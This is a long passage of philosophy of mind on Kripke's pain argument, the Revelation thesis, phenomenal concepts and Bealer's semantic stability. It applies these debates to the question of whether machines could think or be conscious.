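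The same explanation fails for pain. It would require a creature with something that feels exactly like pain but isn't pain, and whatever feels like pain is pain. Kripke imagines God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, and making creatures who feel that motion as heat is a separate task. To create C-fibre stimulation, he only has to make creatures with the right nerves. But it seems he would then have to do something more to make them feel it as pain rather than as a tickle or nothing at all. If so, pain and C-fibre stimulation are different things. Kripke thought this counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism, though he allowed that materialists might find some other explanation.

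*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* denies that the cases differ, since we could define heat as the sensation of heat, just as we define pain as the sensation of pain. But this changes the subject, because a fire is hot even when nobody feels it. Joseph Levine responds more cautiously in *Materialism and Qualia*, arguing that Kripke's intuition reveals a gap in what we can explain but doesn't show that the identity is false. Molecular motion explains why mercury expands in a thermometer, but nothing we know about C-fibres explains why stimulating them hurts.

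In Chalmers's terms, the primary and secondary intensions of "pain" coincide. In a scenario where people feel exactly as we do when they stub a toe but have quite different nerves, "pain" picks out that feeling whether we suppose the scenario is actual or treat it as a way things might have gone. A table for pain like the one for water would have identical rows, so we don't have to find out which row is ours, as chemists did for water.

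### What Revelation claims

Kripke makes a claim about what pain is, whereas Philip Goff and Martine Nida-Rümelin make one about what people know. Nida-Rümelin holds that to grasp a felt quality is to understand what having it essentially consists in. Goff distinguishes transparent concepts from opaque ones. The concept of a triangle is transparent because anyone who has it can work out that a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, while the concept of water is opaque because nobody can work out from it that water is H2O. In *A posteriori physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong*, Goff (2011) claims only that concepts of experience are not opaque, whereas Chalmers and Jackson rely on claims about concepts of every kind.

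The thesis behind this is *Revelation*. Liu, in *Phenomenal Experience and the Thesis of Revelation*, states it roughly as follows:

Having an experience with felt quality Q puts a person in a position to know that Q is X, where "X" captures the essence of Q.

She doesn't have to be able to put X into words. If someone asks her what the taste of Vegemite is, she may be able to say only that it is like *that*.

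Revelation is easy to confuse with weaker claims. Stoljar (2006), in *The Argument from Revelation*, separates it from two of them and compares each with what a person might know about a diamond:

| Claim | What someone with an itch can know | Similar knowledge about diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | That she has an itch | That there is a diamond in her pocket |
| Understanding | What an itch is, in the everyday sense | What diamonds are, well enough to recognise them at a jeweller's |
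| Revelation | The essence of itching | What diamonds are made of and how their atoms are arranged |

Most people who own diamonds know nothing about crystals. The same could be true of pain, so knowing when we are in pain doesn't show that we know what pain essentially is.

Kripke's argument doesn't show this either. A person can point at some H2O and know, of that stuff, that it is water, without knowing that water is H2O. Stoljar thinks Kripke is committed only to this sort of knowledge about pain: someone in pain knows, of the feeling she has, that it is pain. Suppose pain is C-fibre stimulation. Whatever feels like pain would still be pain, but a person could feel it all her life without finding out that it is C-fibre stimulation.

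Two-dimensional semantics offers another route to Revelation:

1. To understand pain is to know the property that pain, and nothing else, has in every scenario taken as actual.
2. For pain, this is also the property that pain, and nothing else, has in every counterfactual world.
3. So to understand pain is to know its essence.

The second premise expresses the idea that the two intensions coincide. Stoljar questions the first premise, which is plausible for water because people who understand "water" know that it is the clear liquid in lakes. But if understanding pain consists in knowing, of a certain feeling, that it is pain, then people can understand pain without knowing any such identifying truth about it. So the coincidence of the two intensions doesn't establish Revelation on its own.

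### Lewis's choice

David Lewis, in *Should a materialist believe in qualia?*, which first appeared in 1995, accepted that Revelation is part of the everyday conception of experience but argued that materialists must reject it. (He called it the Identification Thesis, and "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, sets out the problem as four claims that cannot all be true. With pain as the example, they are:

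1. If Fred is in pain, he is in a position to know the essence of pain.
2. Fred is in pain.
3. It is part of the essence of pain that pain is a certain physical state, P.
4. Fred is not in a position to know that pain is P.

The second and fourth claims are true of anyone who has a headache and knows no neuroscience. Materialists accept the third, so they have to deny the first. If Revelation were true, people could learn about their neurons by having headaches, but, as Lewis remarks, "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!"

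Lewis proposed to keep the rest of the everyday conception. Felt qualities still enable people to recognise and imagine experiences, cause pleasure and disgust, and lead people to judge that two colours nearly match. Some physical states probably do all this, and Lewis said these states deserve the name "qualia" imperfectly but well enough. Robert Adams replied in *Qualia* (1995) that a materialist who gives up the identification of qualia has given up "much too much".

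One reason to side with Lewis is that Revelation rules out far more than materialism. Stoljar imagines one person who says that having an experience is being a thought in the mind of God, and another who says it is an arrangement of pumpkins. People have experiences without knowing that either claim is true, so the same argument would refute both. Anyone who accepts Revelation has to treat itches and pains as basic ingredients of the world that nobody can explain as anything else.

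Stoljar also doubts that Revelation is part of common sense. Most people think that foxes feel pain, but it is not credible that a fox in a trap knows the essence of pain. A defender can answer that a fox lacks the necessary concepts, and that Revelation applies only to creatures who can reflect on what they feel. This restriction makes the thesis easier to believe but makes it look less like something everyone already accepts.

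### Concepts that refer without disclosing

In *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, Goff describes how physicalists have changed their approach. Earlier physicalists held that people think of pain only as whatever state has certain causes and effects. Many now accept that people also have *phenomenal concepts*, which they apply to an experience directly, on the basis of having it. The philosopher Brian Loar gave the best-known account of these concepts in 1990. Someone who keeps coming across an unfamiliar plant may learn to recognise it and think of it as "one of those", without knowing its name or any botany. Loar held that people recognise their own experiences in a similar way, but they recognise the plant by how it looks, which is not essential to it, and recognise pain by feeling it.

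Papineau suggested that a phenomenal concept works a little like quotation marks. A writer can mention a word by putting the word itself in quotation marks, and a person can think about the experience of seeing red by having or imagining that experience and using it to refer to experiences of the same type. On this account, the concept refers to the experience without relying on a description that something else might have fitted, which agrees with what Kripke said about pain. But a person can use an experience in this way without learning what it consists in, just as a writer can quote a word without learning its etymology.

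This gives materialists the alternative explanation Kripke asked for. People have two concepts of a single state, one from neuroscience and one from feeling it, and nothing in either concept leads them to the other. Pain and C-fibre stimulation therefore seem separable even if they are one thing. Pereira defends a version of this reply in which people mistake a difference between two concepts for a difference between two properties.

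Goff objects that this view is as far from common sense as the older physicalism. If the concept of pain is opaque, a person who thinks about pain in terms of how it feels learns nothing from this about what it is for someone to feel that way. A middle position is that the concept reveals part of the nature of pain but not all of it. For example, people may know by reflection that pains can be more or less intense, without knowing what else there is to them.

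Helen Yetter-Chappell raises a different problem. She describes an agent who knows all the general physical facts and has phenomenal concepts, and whose mind is wired so that she can immediately work out which physical state each experience is. Yetter-Chappell argues that the agent would know this a priori. If so, we fail to see the connection because of our wiring, not because of a limit on reflection itself. But even this agent has to start with the physical facts, which she doesn't learn by having experiences such as headaches.

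### Could a felt quality be a natural kind?

The natural-kind strategy, which looks for whatever underlies the ordinary signs of consciousness, seems to assume that "conscious" works like "water". Peter Carruthers says that it doesn't, because people use such words for the felt qualities themselves and not for whatever underlies them. Bayne and Shea construct an argument against their own strategy from this idea:

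1. The concept of consciousness is a phenomenal concept.
2. No phenomenal concept is a natural-kind concept.
3. The strategy can succeed only if the concept of consciousness is a natural-kind concept.
4. So the strategy cannot succeed.

They accept the first premise but question the other two. A person could intend to refer both to a felt quality and to a natural kind if she thinks the felt quality is a natural kind. The strategy also requires only that consciousness *is* a natural kind, whatever people intend. Lightning would still be an electrical discharge even if someone used the word just for the flash in the sky and never thought about what it is.

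Bayne and Shea reply to Revelation by distinguishing a light version from a heavy one. On the light version, a person in pain knows what it is like because she feels it, and nothing about how it feels is hidden from her. Bayne and Shea grant this, but say that such "knowing" is just having the experience. On the heavy version, applying the concept of pain reveals substantial truths about pain. Bayne and Shea ask what these truths are, and the only example they have found is Goff's, that all pain is bad. This is compatible with pain being a natural kind. To use Revelation against the search for pain's hidden essence, someone would have to name a truth that is incompatible with pain having such an essence.

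That places the burden of proof correctly, but it does not refute Goff, because the truths in question may be impossible to put into words. Liu reports an argument of Lewis's that could help Goff. If Revelation is true and an experience such as pain has an internal structure, the person having it should be able to notice that structure. People notice none in many simple experiences, so those experiences have none. If so, their essences could not consist of molecules or steps in a computation. But the argument assumes Revelation, and Bayne and Shea have asked why anyone should accept the heavy version.

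### From feeling to thinking

Even if Revelation is true of pain, it may not be true of thought. Someone who adds up a bill may be unable to say what the adding felt like, or whether it felt like anything.

Some philosophers hold that thinking has a feel of its own, and that this feel determines what a thought is about. They call this *phenomenal intentionality*. Consider the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about relatives who come to stay or about trips to see them. The words are the same, but thinking one seems to be a different experience from thinking the other. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that a creature with exactly the same experiences as a person would share much of what that person thinks, even if its environment were very different. David Pitt argued in 2004 that people can tell immediately which thought they are having, and that they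 could not do this unless each thought had a distinctive feel.

Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, extends the idea to belief. He holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced. For example, during the 2020 American election he at first doubted that Joe Biden would win, grew more confident as the votes came in, and finally felt convinced. His main argument concerns Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife, though he has no good evidence for it and never feels anxious or calls the police. Karl's conviction has almost none of the normal effects of a belief. Yet Karl is irrational, and Smithies thinks that only beliefs are subject to the standards Karl violates. He concludes that the conviction is a belief, whatever its causes and effects.

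If Smithies is right, a functionalist account of belief is wrong, and so is Schwitzgebel's dispositional one. But Smithies's argument is of limited help to someone who wants to exclude machines. Suppose people criticise a machine for ignoring evidence or contradicting itself. If this criticism uses the standards that apply only to beliefs, the machine has beliefs, and Smithies's theory implies that it can feel convinced. He could reply that a machine without feelings can malfunction but can't be irrational. That is plausible, but it relies on a link between rationality and feeling that Karl's case doesn't establish, because Karl has feelings.

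Philosophers also disagree about whether thinking feels like anything beyond inner speech, images and bodily sensations. Smithies thinks it obviously does. Others look for this extra feel and don't find it. This disagreement is a problem for the claim that thinking reveals its own nature to anyone who thinks, though it doesn't show which side is right.

Unconscious belief is a more direct problem. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and Freud's patient had an order in mind that he was not aware of. Smithies says that sleeping people have beliefs because they are disposed to feel convinced, and that repression can keep such a disposition from showing itself. This may be true, but a disposition is not an experience, so Revelation doesn't apply to it. Feeling convinced that Paris is the capital might reveal the nature of that feeling without revealing what kept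 the belief in place overnight, which was a stored representation if Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right.

### Thoughts that depend on surroundings

According to *externalism*, what a person thinks depends partly on things outside her. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth may have the same feelings and images but think about different liquids, and neither can tell by reflection which liquid it is. In 1979 Tyler Burge gave an example in which the thought depends on how other people use a word. A man thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and his doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in joints. If he had grown up, physically the same, among people who also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, he would have had a different thought, which would have been true.

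This seems to threaten people's knowledge of their own minds. Suppose someone carries a sleeping woman from Earth to Twin Earth, where she stays for many years. Externalists usually say that her "water" thoughts gradually come to be about XYZ, though she notices no change. Burge replied in 1988 that she still knows what she is thinking. When she thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", the thought she reports is part of the thought in which she reports it. "Water" therefore means the same in both, so she cannot be wrong.

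Burge's reply gives her the sort of knowledge that Stoljar calls self-presentation. She knows that she has a certain thought, as someone may know that she has a diamond. She doesn't know by reflection what makes it that thought, or even whether she had the same thought before the move. Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that externalism leads to absurdity if people know too much in this way:

1. A person can know by reflection that she is thinking that water is wet.
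2. If externalism is true, she can also know by reflection that nobody could think this unless water existed.
3. So she could know by reflection that water exists.

Many externalists reply that the second premise is too strong, because chemists in a world without water might have formed the concept of water from theory. Others deny that the knowledge in the first premise is a priori in the relevant sense. On either view, a person can know what she thinks without knowing by reflection everything that thinking it consists in.

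A defender of transparency can concede that having a thought doesn't reveal the part of its nature that depends on the thinker's surroundings. Smithies grants that two people with identical experiences may think about different things because their environments differ. He claims only that, when the environment stays the same, a difference in thought makes a difference to experience. Thoughts about arithmetic may not depend on surroundings at all, as Chalmers suggested when he described a being that thinks without senses. So externalism doesn't refute transparency for every thought, but it does mean that having a thought about water doesn't reveal that thought's whole nature, and the same is true of a great many ordinary thoughts.

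### From transparency to a verdict on machines

Suppose that all these objections fail, and that both pain and thought are fully transparent. It would still not follow that machines lack them. Stoljar points out that even if having an itch reveals its essence, a person has still to learn who else has one. She might wonder whether the dean has a similar itch, and whether it lasted through the faculty meeting. Whether a computer has one is a question of the same sort. An argument against machines therefore needs another premise:

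1. By having experiences, people are in a position to know the essence of experience.
2. This essence is not a physical state or a pattern of causes and effects.
3. Nothing with that essence could belong to a machine, or accompany or result from anything that happens in one.
4. So no machine has experiences.

The first two premises don't support the third, because they apply to brains as much as to computers. In Kripke's story, God had something more to do after he made C-fibres, but nothing suggests that he could do it only for nerves. To defend the third premise by reflection alone, someone would have to find something in the revealed essence that is compatible with living cells but not with silicon. But having a headache reveals nothing about cells. If the essence is as simple as Lewis's argument implies, it has no parts that could conflict with how a machine is built.

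Reflecting on how unified experience seems does not show that computers can't have it. A person who hears a bell while looking at a lake has one experience with both in it, even though the brain, like a computer, is a collection of many small parts. If the brain's parts work together in some special way that a computer's parts don't, people had to learn this by studying brains and computers.

Transparency rules out one way machines might have turned out to be incapable of thought. If thought reveals its whole essence, that essence can't be a process that only living cells can carry out, or a computation that people have to discover, because people don't learn about either just by having thoughts. Liu argues that Revelation also conflicts with functionalism, because having a pain doesn't put anyone in a position to know enough about pain's causes and effects to distinguish it from every other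 feeling. Someone who accepts Revelation therefore can't show that machines feel pain by defining pain as a causal role. She could still discover a law of nature that connects experience with living cells, or with the right computation.

Revelation might also be too narrow to rule out machine experience. A person who has felt pain might know the essence of pain, but a machine's experiences could be unlike any that a human has had. To rule them all out, people would need to know the essence of consciousness in general. Simon's *What Is Acquaintance with Consciousness?* treats the claim that our most general concept of consciousness acquaints us with what it refers to as a separate claim. Someone could accept this about the concepts of pain and red without accepting it about the concept of consciousness.

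Illusionists draw the opposite conclusion from a demanding concept of consciousness. As Brown and Papineau describe them, they hold that this concept is incompatible with any physical realisation and that everything about human beings is physical, so they conclude that neither machines nor people are conscious in that sense. Lewis's imperfect substitutes are no reason to favour people either, since a machine might also have states that let it recognise things, respond to them and judge how alike they are.

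Chalmers shows that someone can hold both views at once. He believes that concepts of experience pick out their objects by their intrinsic nature, and he rejects materialism partly for that reason. Yet in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he argued that a silicon system with the same detailed organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. He thinks laws of nature connect experience to this organisation, not that the two are identical, and he supports the connection with the case in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time. According to Shea, Chalmers also holds a priori that when information is available to guide what a subject says and does, this is a reason to think the subject is conscious of it. If he is right and this applies to machines, reflection gives people a reason to think some machines are conscious.

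## Bealer's case that "think" does not depend on hidden facts

Bealer argues that "think" does not work like "water". What "water" means depends partly on which liquid happens to fill the speakers' lakes. He holds that nothing comparable is true of "think", so people can know what the word stands for without discovering a hidden fact about thinkers. Someone can accept this and still doubt that thinking reveals its own nature to the thinker. Bealer's reply to the argument from an unknown essence is the most general one, since it covers belief and understanding as well as feelings.

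Bealer aims to defend philosophy against the sciences. His *autonomy* thesis is that philosophers could in principle answer most of philosophy's central questions without relying substantively on science, if anyone can answer them at all. His *authority* thesis is that when both fields address such a question, philosophy could usually provide the stronger support for its answer. The central questions include what mind, intelligence and consciousness must be, as opposed to what they happen to be. The qualification "in principle" matters because the answers might take beings much cleverer than we are. But even they could not discover the composition of water without chemistry, so Bealer has to show that the mind is different.

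### Stable and unstable terms

An expression is *semantically stable* if, necessarily, it means the same in any language group whose epistemic situation is qualitatively identical to ours. An epistemic situation is, roughly, how things seem to people and what evidence they have. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Twin Earth had evidence just like that of people on Earth, but their word "water" meant XYZ. So "water" is unstable, as are "gold", "heat", "beech" and "elm". The words "and", "some", "7", "true" and "property" are stable, because any group in our epistemic situation would mean the same by them as we do.

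Bealer compares whole communities because what a person means by a word can depend on the experts around them, as in Burge's example of the man with arthritis. Two communities whose experts follow different conventions are not in the same epistemic situation.

Bealer hypothesizes that most of philosophy's central terms are stable, including "conscious", "pain", "think", "believe", "know" and "understand". He allows that "time", "space" and "cause" may have unstable uses. He believes that "alive" is stable too, but leaves it off his list because the case is less clear.

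### What it takes to show that water must be H2O

Bealer next claims that a posteriori necessities arise only for unstable terms. He supports this by looking at how philosophers argue for such necessities. The case for water begins with the Twin Earth intuition that XYZ is not water. By an intuition, Bealer means that something seems true to someone on reflection, which is different from believing it. But people also have the contrary intuition that some water could have turned out to contain no hydrogen. If each side just called the other's intuition mistaken, there would be a stalemate.

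Defenders of the claim that water necessarily contains hydrogen break the stalemate by rephrasing the contrary intuition, as Kripke did. They say the real possibility is that a group with evidence just like ours says "some water contains no hydrogen" and speaks truly. Opponents cannot explain away the Twin Earth intuition in the same way, because they think that people in qualitatively identical epistemic situations always mean the same thing by their words. For them, the rephrased report is equivalent to the original.

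### Con-fibres

Suppose that all and only the conscious things on Earth have a microstructure that Bealer calls "Con-fibers", made ultimately of hydrogen, oxygen, carbon and so on. On another planet, our doubles behave exactly as we do, but their behaviour goes with the firing of different fibres, made of X, Y and Z. Bealer grants that nobody could be certain that the doubles are conscious, because behaviour never guarantees a mind. But it would not be counterintuitive to say that they are, whereas it is counterintuitive to say that XYZ is water, and the argument about water starts from that intuition.

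Bealer (1994) had already used this kind of example for pain in *Mental Properties*. The doubles' dentists inject something they call "anesthetic", and the doubles confess under torture. Again, it would not be odd to say that they feel pain, whatever their nerves are made of.

Rephrasing fails too. Let S be any sentence that consists entirely of stable terms, and suppose that S seems possible:

1. Rephrased, the intuition is that a group in our epistemic situation could assert S and speak truly.
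2. Because S is stable, that group would mean by S what we mean by it.
3. So what they would truly assert is S itself, and S is possible after all.

### Sentences that mix the two

"Something could be conscious without having Con-fibres" is harder to handle, because "conscious" is stable but "Con-fibres" is not. Another group might use "Con-fibres" for some other structure, so the rephrased sentence could be true even if the original is false. Bealer replaces the unstable term with a stable description that keeps what matters to the philosophical point.

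In *Mental Properties* he does this for C-fibres. If C-fibres have a hidden essence, as water does, then nothing counts as a C-fibre unless it has certain non-conscious parts that work together. Suppose that biologists count them, perhaps molecule by molecule, and find at least 74,985,263. Any group in our situation would mean what we do by that number, and by "part", "function" and "conscious". Bealer can then argue as follows:

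1. There could be a being that is in pain but has no part made up of 74,985,263 or more functionally related non-conscious parts.
2. If being in pain is the same property as having firing C-fibres, then necessarily anything in pain has firing C-fibres.
3. Necessarily, anything with firing C-fibres has some part made up of at least that many.
4. So being in pain is not the same property as having firing C-fibres.

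The argument is valid, and premise 3 is Bealer's opponents' own view. Premise 1 is more open to question. Materialists could use Pereira's reply that people mistake two concepts of one property for two properties. The concept of pain includes nothing about how many parts a creature has, so pain might seem possible without a certain number of parts even if it isn't. Bealer would answer that his opponents accept most intuitions as evidence, so they need a special reason to reject this one now that they can't rephrase it. He is more cautious about the stronger claim that something could feel pain without many parts at all, and admits that many people don't find it obvious.

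### Is "think" stable, or only "pain"?

Bealer says that each term on his list is intuitively stable, but he discusses only "pain" in detail. "Pain" is a term for a certain felt quality, and people in a qualitatively identical situation would feel the same quality. This reasoning extends to "think" only if thinking is also a felt quality, and philosophers disagree about that.

He could argue instead that a group without thoughts would have no evidence and make no assertions, so any group in our epistemic situation must think. But suppose that a computation, C, underlies sensible answers in human beings, while a biological process, B, underlies them in the other group. If "think" names whatever underlies such answers, our word names C and theirs names B. Strictly speaking, they don't think but do something very similar, like the AI systems that Chalmers imagined "schminking". Bealer would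 find this absurd, since those people weigh evidence and make assertions. But someone who believes that "think" names a hidden kind could reply that "evidence" and "assert" do too.

Bealer's definition doesn't settle whether "think" depends on hidden facts. He says we must understand "qualitatively identical epistemic situation" so that water could have turned out to lack hydrogen, but the four-colour theorem, a proved result about colouring maps, could not have turned out false. We can use these examples to apply the phrase to chemistry and mathematics, but not to "think". His claim about "think" therefore rests on people's intuition that any community in our position would mean the same by the word.

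### Stability or ignorance?

People can have a Twin Earth intuition about a kind without knowing what it is made of, as long as they suppose that it is made of something. Bealer points out that they have such intuitions even about chemical claims they know to be false. If chemists had been deceived and the water on Earth were really ABC, the XYZ on another planet would still not be water. He uses this to answer the objection that people don't have the intuition about pain because they don't really believe that pain and C-fibres go together. The same reply applies to the objection that people lack the intuition about consciousness only because nobody knows what produces it.

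This is a good reply, but people who imagine that water is ABC already assume that composition is what matters, whereas nobody knows what sort of underlying feature matters for thought. The Con-fibres example changes only what the fibres are made of. If thinking is a computation, our doubles may well perform it too, so people would have no reason to deny that the doubles think. The example is evidence that "conscious" doesn't name a kind of material, but "think" may still name a hidden kind of organisation.

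Testing that possibility requires changing the organisation. Most people judge that Block's imaginary machine, which only looks up stored replies, isn't intelligent. This resembles the intuition that Bealer says is missing, since the machine seems like a thinker on the surface but people withhold the word because of how it works inside. Bealer could reply that stability depends on whether a word's *meaning* depends on hidden facts about the speakers' world. Perhaps every community in our situation would have a concept of thinking that excludes looking up replies.

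A better test would vary the facts about people. Suppose scientists discovered that human brains also work by looking up stored replies. People might conclude that they had never had a thought, or that thinking consists in looking things up. If they would count Block's machine as a thinker in that case but not otherwise, then what "think" applies to depends on hidden facts about human beings, and the word is unstable. It is hard to believe that they would decide they had never thought. Putnam similarly expected that people who discovered they were artefacts would not decide they had never been conscious.

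### Before chemistry

Bealer's test also assumes that speakers have the Twin Earth intuition about a word like "water" when they consider the case. In *The Origins of Modal Error*, Bealer (2004) says that nobody had beliefs about Twin Earth until Putnam described it, but that most people had the intuition as soon as they met the example. Those people had grown up with modern chemistry. Someone in 1700 who heard about a distant liquid just like water but made of different particles might have had no intuition either way. Bealer's test would then have given her no grounds for calling "water" unstable, although it was.

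Bealer's theory of concepts suggests an answer. In *Concept Possession*, Bealer (1998) argues that as people become more intelligent, they have intuitions about more questions. On his view, someone who would still have no intuition about a case however intelligent she became doesn't fully possess the concepts involved. So the speaker of 1700 might have had the intuition if she had been able to think about the case well enough. But by the same standard, the fact that people now lack a Twin Earth intuition about "conscious" doesn't show that more intelligent people would lack it, so Bealer can claim at most a presumption in favour of stability.

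### Rejecting the list without begging the question

Bealer says it would be "ad hoc" to deny his hypothesis without an argument, and that he knows of no argument that isn't tendentious or question-begging. A critic who says that "think" is unstable because thought is a natural kind begs the question. But she could ask people whether Block's machine thinks, given different suppositions about the human brain, which doesn't assume either answer. She could also point out that Locke found unconscious thought absurd and psychologists no longer do, though Bealer could reply that the word has changed its meaning. Bealer also notes that an expression can be stable in one sense and unstable in another, so both sides might be right about different uses of "think".

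Bealer accepts that intuitions can be wrong. A principle of early set theory, roughly that every condition determines a set, still seems true to him, although he knows it leads to a contradiction. The intuition that "think" is stable could be mistaken in the same way.

A presumption that "think" is stable isn't enough to defeat the weak version of the argument from an unknown essence; only a proof could do that. But the weak version also assumes that more reflection wouldn't help, and more reflection might help if Bealer is right about what cleverer beings could work out.

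### What stability would mean for machines

If "think" is stable, people can in principle discover by reflection what thinking is, and perhaps also that no machine could do it. But Bealer's own intuitions support the possibility of minds in beings built differently from us. He thinks something could be conscious without Con-fibres. In *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, he calls the intuition that different species could realise intelligence, knowledge and thought in different ways "simply overwhelming", and says it would be unscientific to deny it. These intuitions count against any argument from the concept of thought that only neurons, or only carbon, could support thinking.

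Bealer's treatment of mixed sentences makes the armchair sceptic's position even harder to defend. If "machine" means something made of silicon, "no machine could think" contains an unstable term, and the sceptic needs a stable replacement that makes the same point. "Thing with millions of functionally related non-conscious parts" is too broad, because it fits brains as well as computers. "Thing that someone made for a purpose" is more promising, because "purpose" is on Bealer's list. But the claim that nothing made for a purpose could think isn't intuitive, as Putnam's example of people who discover that they are artefacts suggests. "Thing that is not alive" would suit many sceptics better, but Bealer hesitated to include "alive" on his list.

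### Against functional definitions

Bealer also has a priori arguments against defining thought by its causal role, and these may seem to threaten machines more directly. A functionalist describes how mental states interact with one another and with the world. She then defines thinking as standing in *some* relation that plays the right part in this pattern. In human beings the relation might be a neural one, N, and in Martians a different one. Bealer argues that such a definition gets people's thoughts about their own thinking wrong:

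1. Part of the role of thinking is that if someone is thinking and introspects, she will think that she is thinking.
2. To avoid using "thinking" in its own definition, the functionalist has to replace the word with a variable wherever it occurs, including inside the thought.
3. If N plays the role in human beings, then N must relate an introspecting person to the proposition that she stands in N to something.
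4. By the definition, what she thinks is therefore that she stands in N to something.
5. But what she actually thinks is that she is *thinking*, and thinking isn't N, because creatures without N could think too.

A person and a Martian who each notice that they are thinking can both infer that someone is thinking, and agree about it. They could not share that conclusion if each had been thinking about a different physical relation. The functionalist could leave the word "thinking" inside the thought, but then the definition would be circular.

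*Self-Consciousness* (Bealer 1997) applies the argument to many kinds of functional definition, including those based on a Turing machine's table of states. Philosophers such as Fodor define thinking something as having a sentence with that meaning in a part of the mind they call the "Thinking Box". Bealer replies that they still have to explain what the mind's own word for thinking means, and can't do so without relying on the relation they are trying to define. Others distinguish properties from concepts and say that a person thinks about her thinking under a concept of it. Bealer answers that people also attribute properties to themselves, such as being in pain, and that under the definition they would be attributing a neural property instead.

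The functionalist Sydney Shoemaker responded to the argument by giving up the standard definitions and adopting the sort that Bealer recommends, in which thinking itself is one of the relations that can play the role. These definitions identify thinking by what it does, but they don't construct it from anything physical or computational. Bealer adds in *Self-Consciousness* that even these definitions fail unless thinking is a fully natural relation, because he can construct artificial relations that interact in the same pattern. Wakefield raised a similar problem for computation.

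Bealer (1986), in *The Logical Status of Mind*, argues against definitions of thinking based on information. A print in the snow makes it probable that a rabbit was there, and equally probable that one of Quine's undetached rabbit parts was. Yet a person can think the first without thinking the second. He concludes that thought distinguishes between propositions that the flow of information does not, and that the difference between mental and non-mental things is a matter of logic, unlike the difference between sugar and salt.

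None of these arguments rules out thinking machines, because they apply to neurons as much as to transistors. Thinking is not N, even though people with N think, and it might likewise not be a computation even if every machine that performs the right computation thinks. The argument from self-consciousness relies on the claim that beings physically unlike us could think. If it succeeds, it establishes something close to Searle's narrower claim that running a program isn't by definition enough for thought.

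Bealer says that a law of nature connects a thinker's physical properties with its thoughts, and that the task of cognitive science is to "find the laws". On his view, then, people might know by reflection what thinking is and still need to investigate whether a particular machine thinks.
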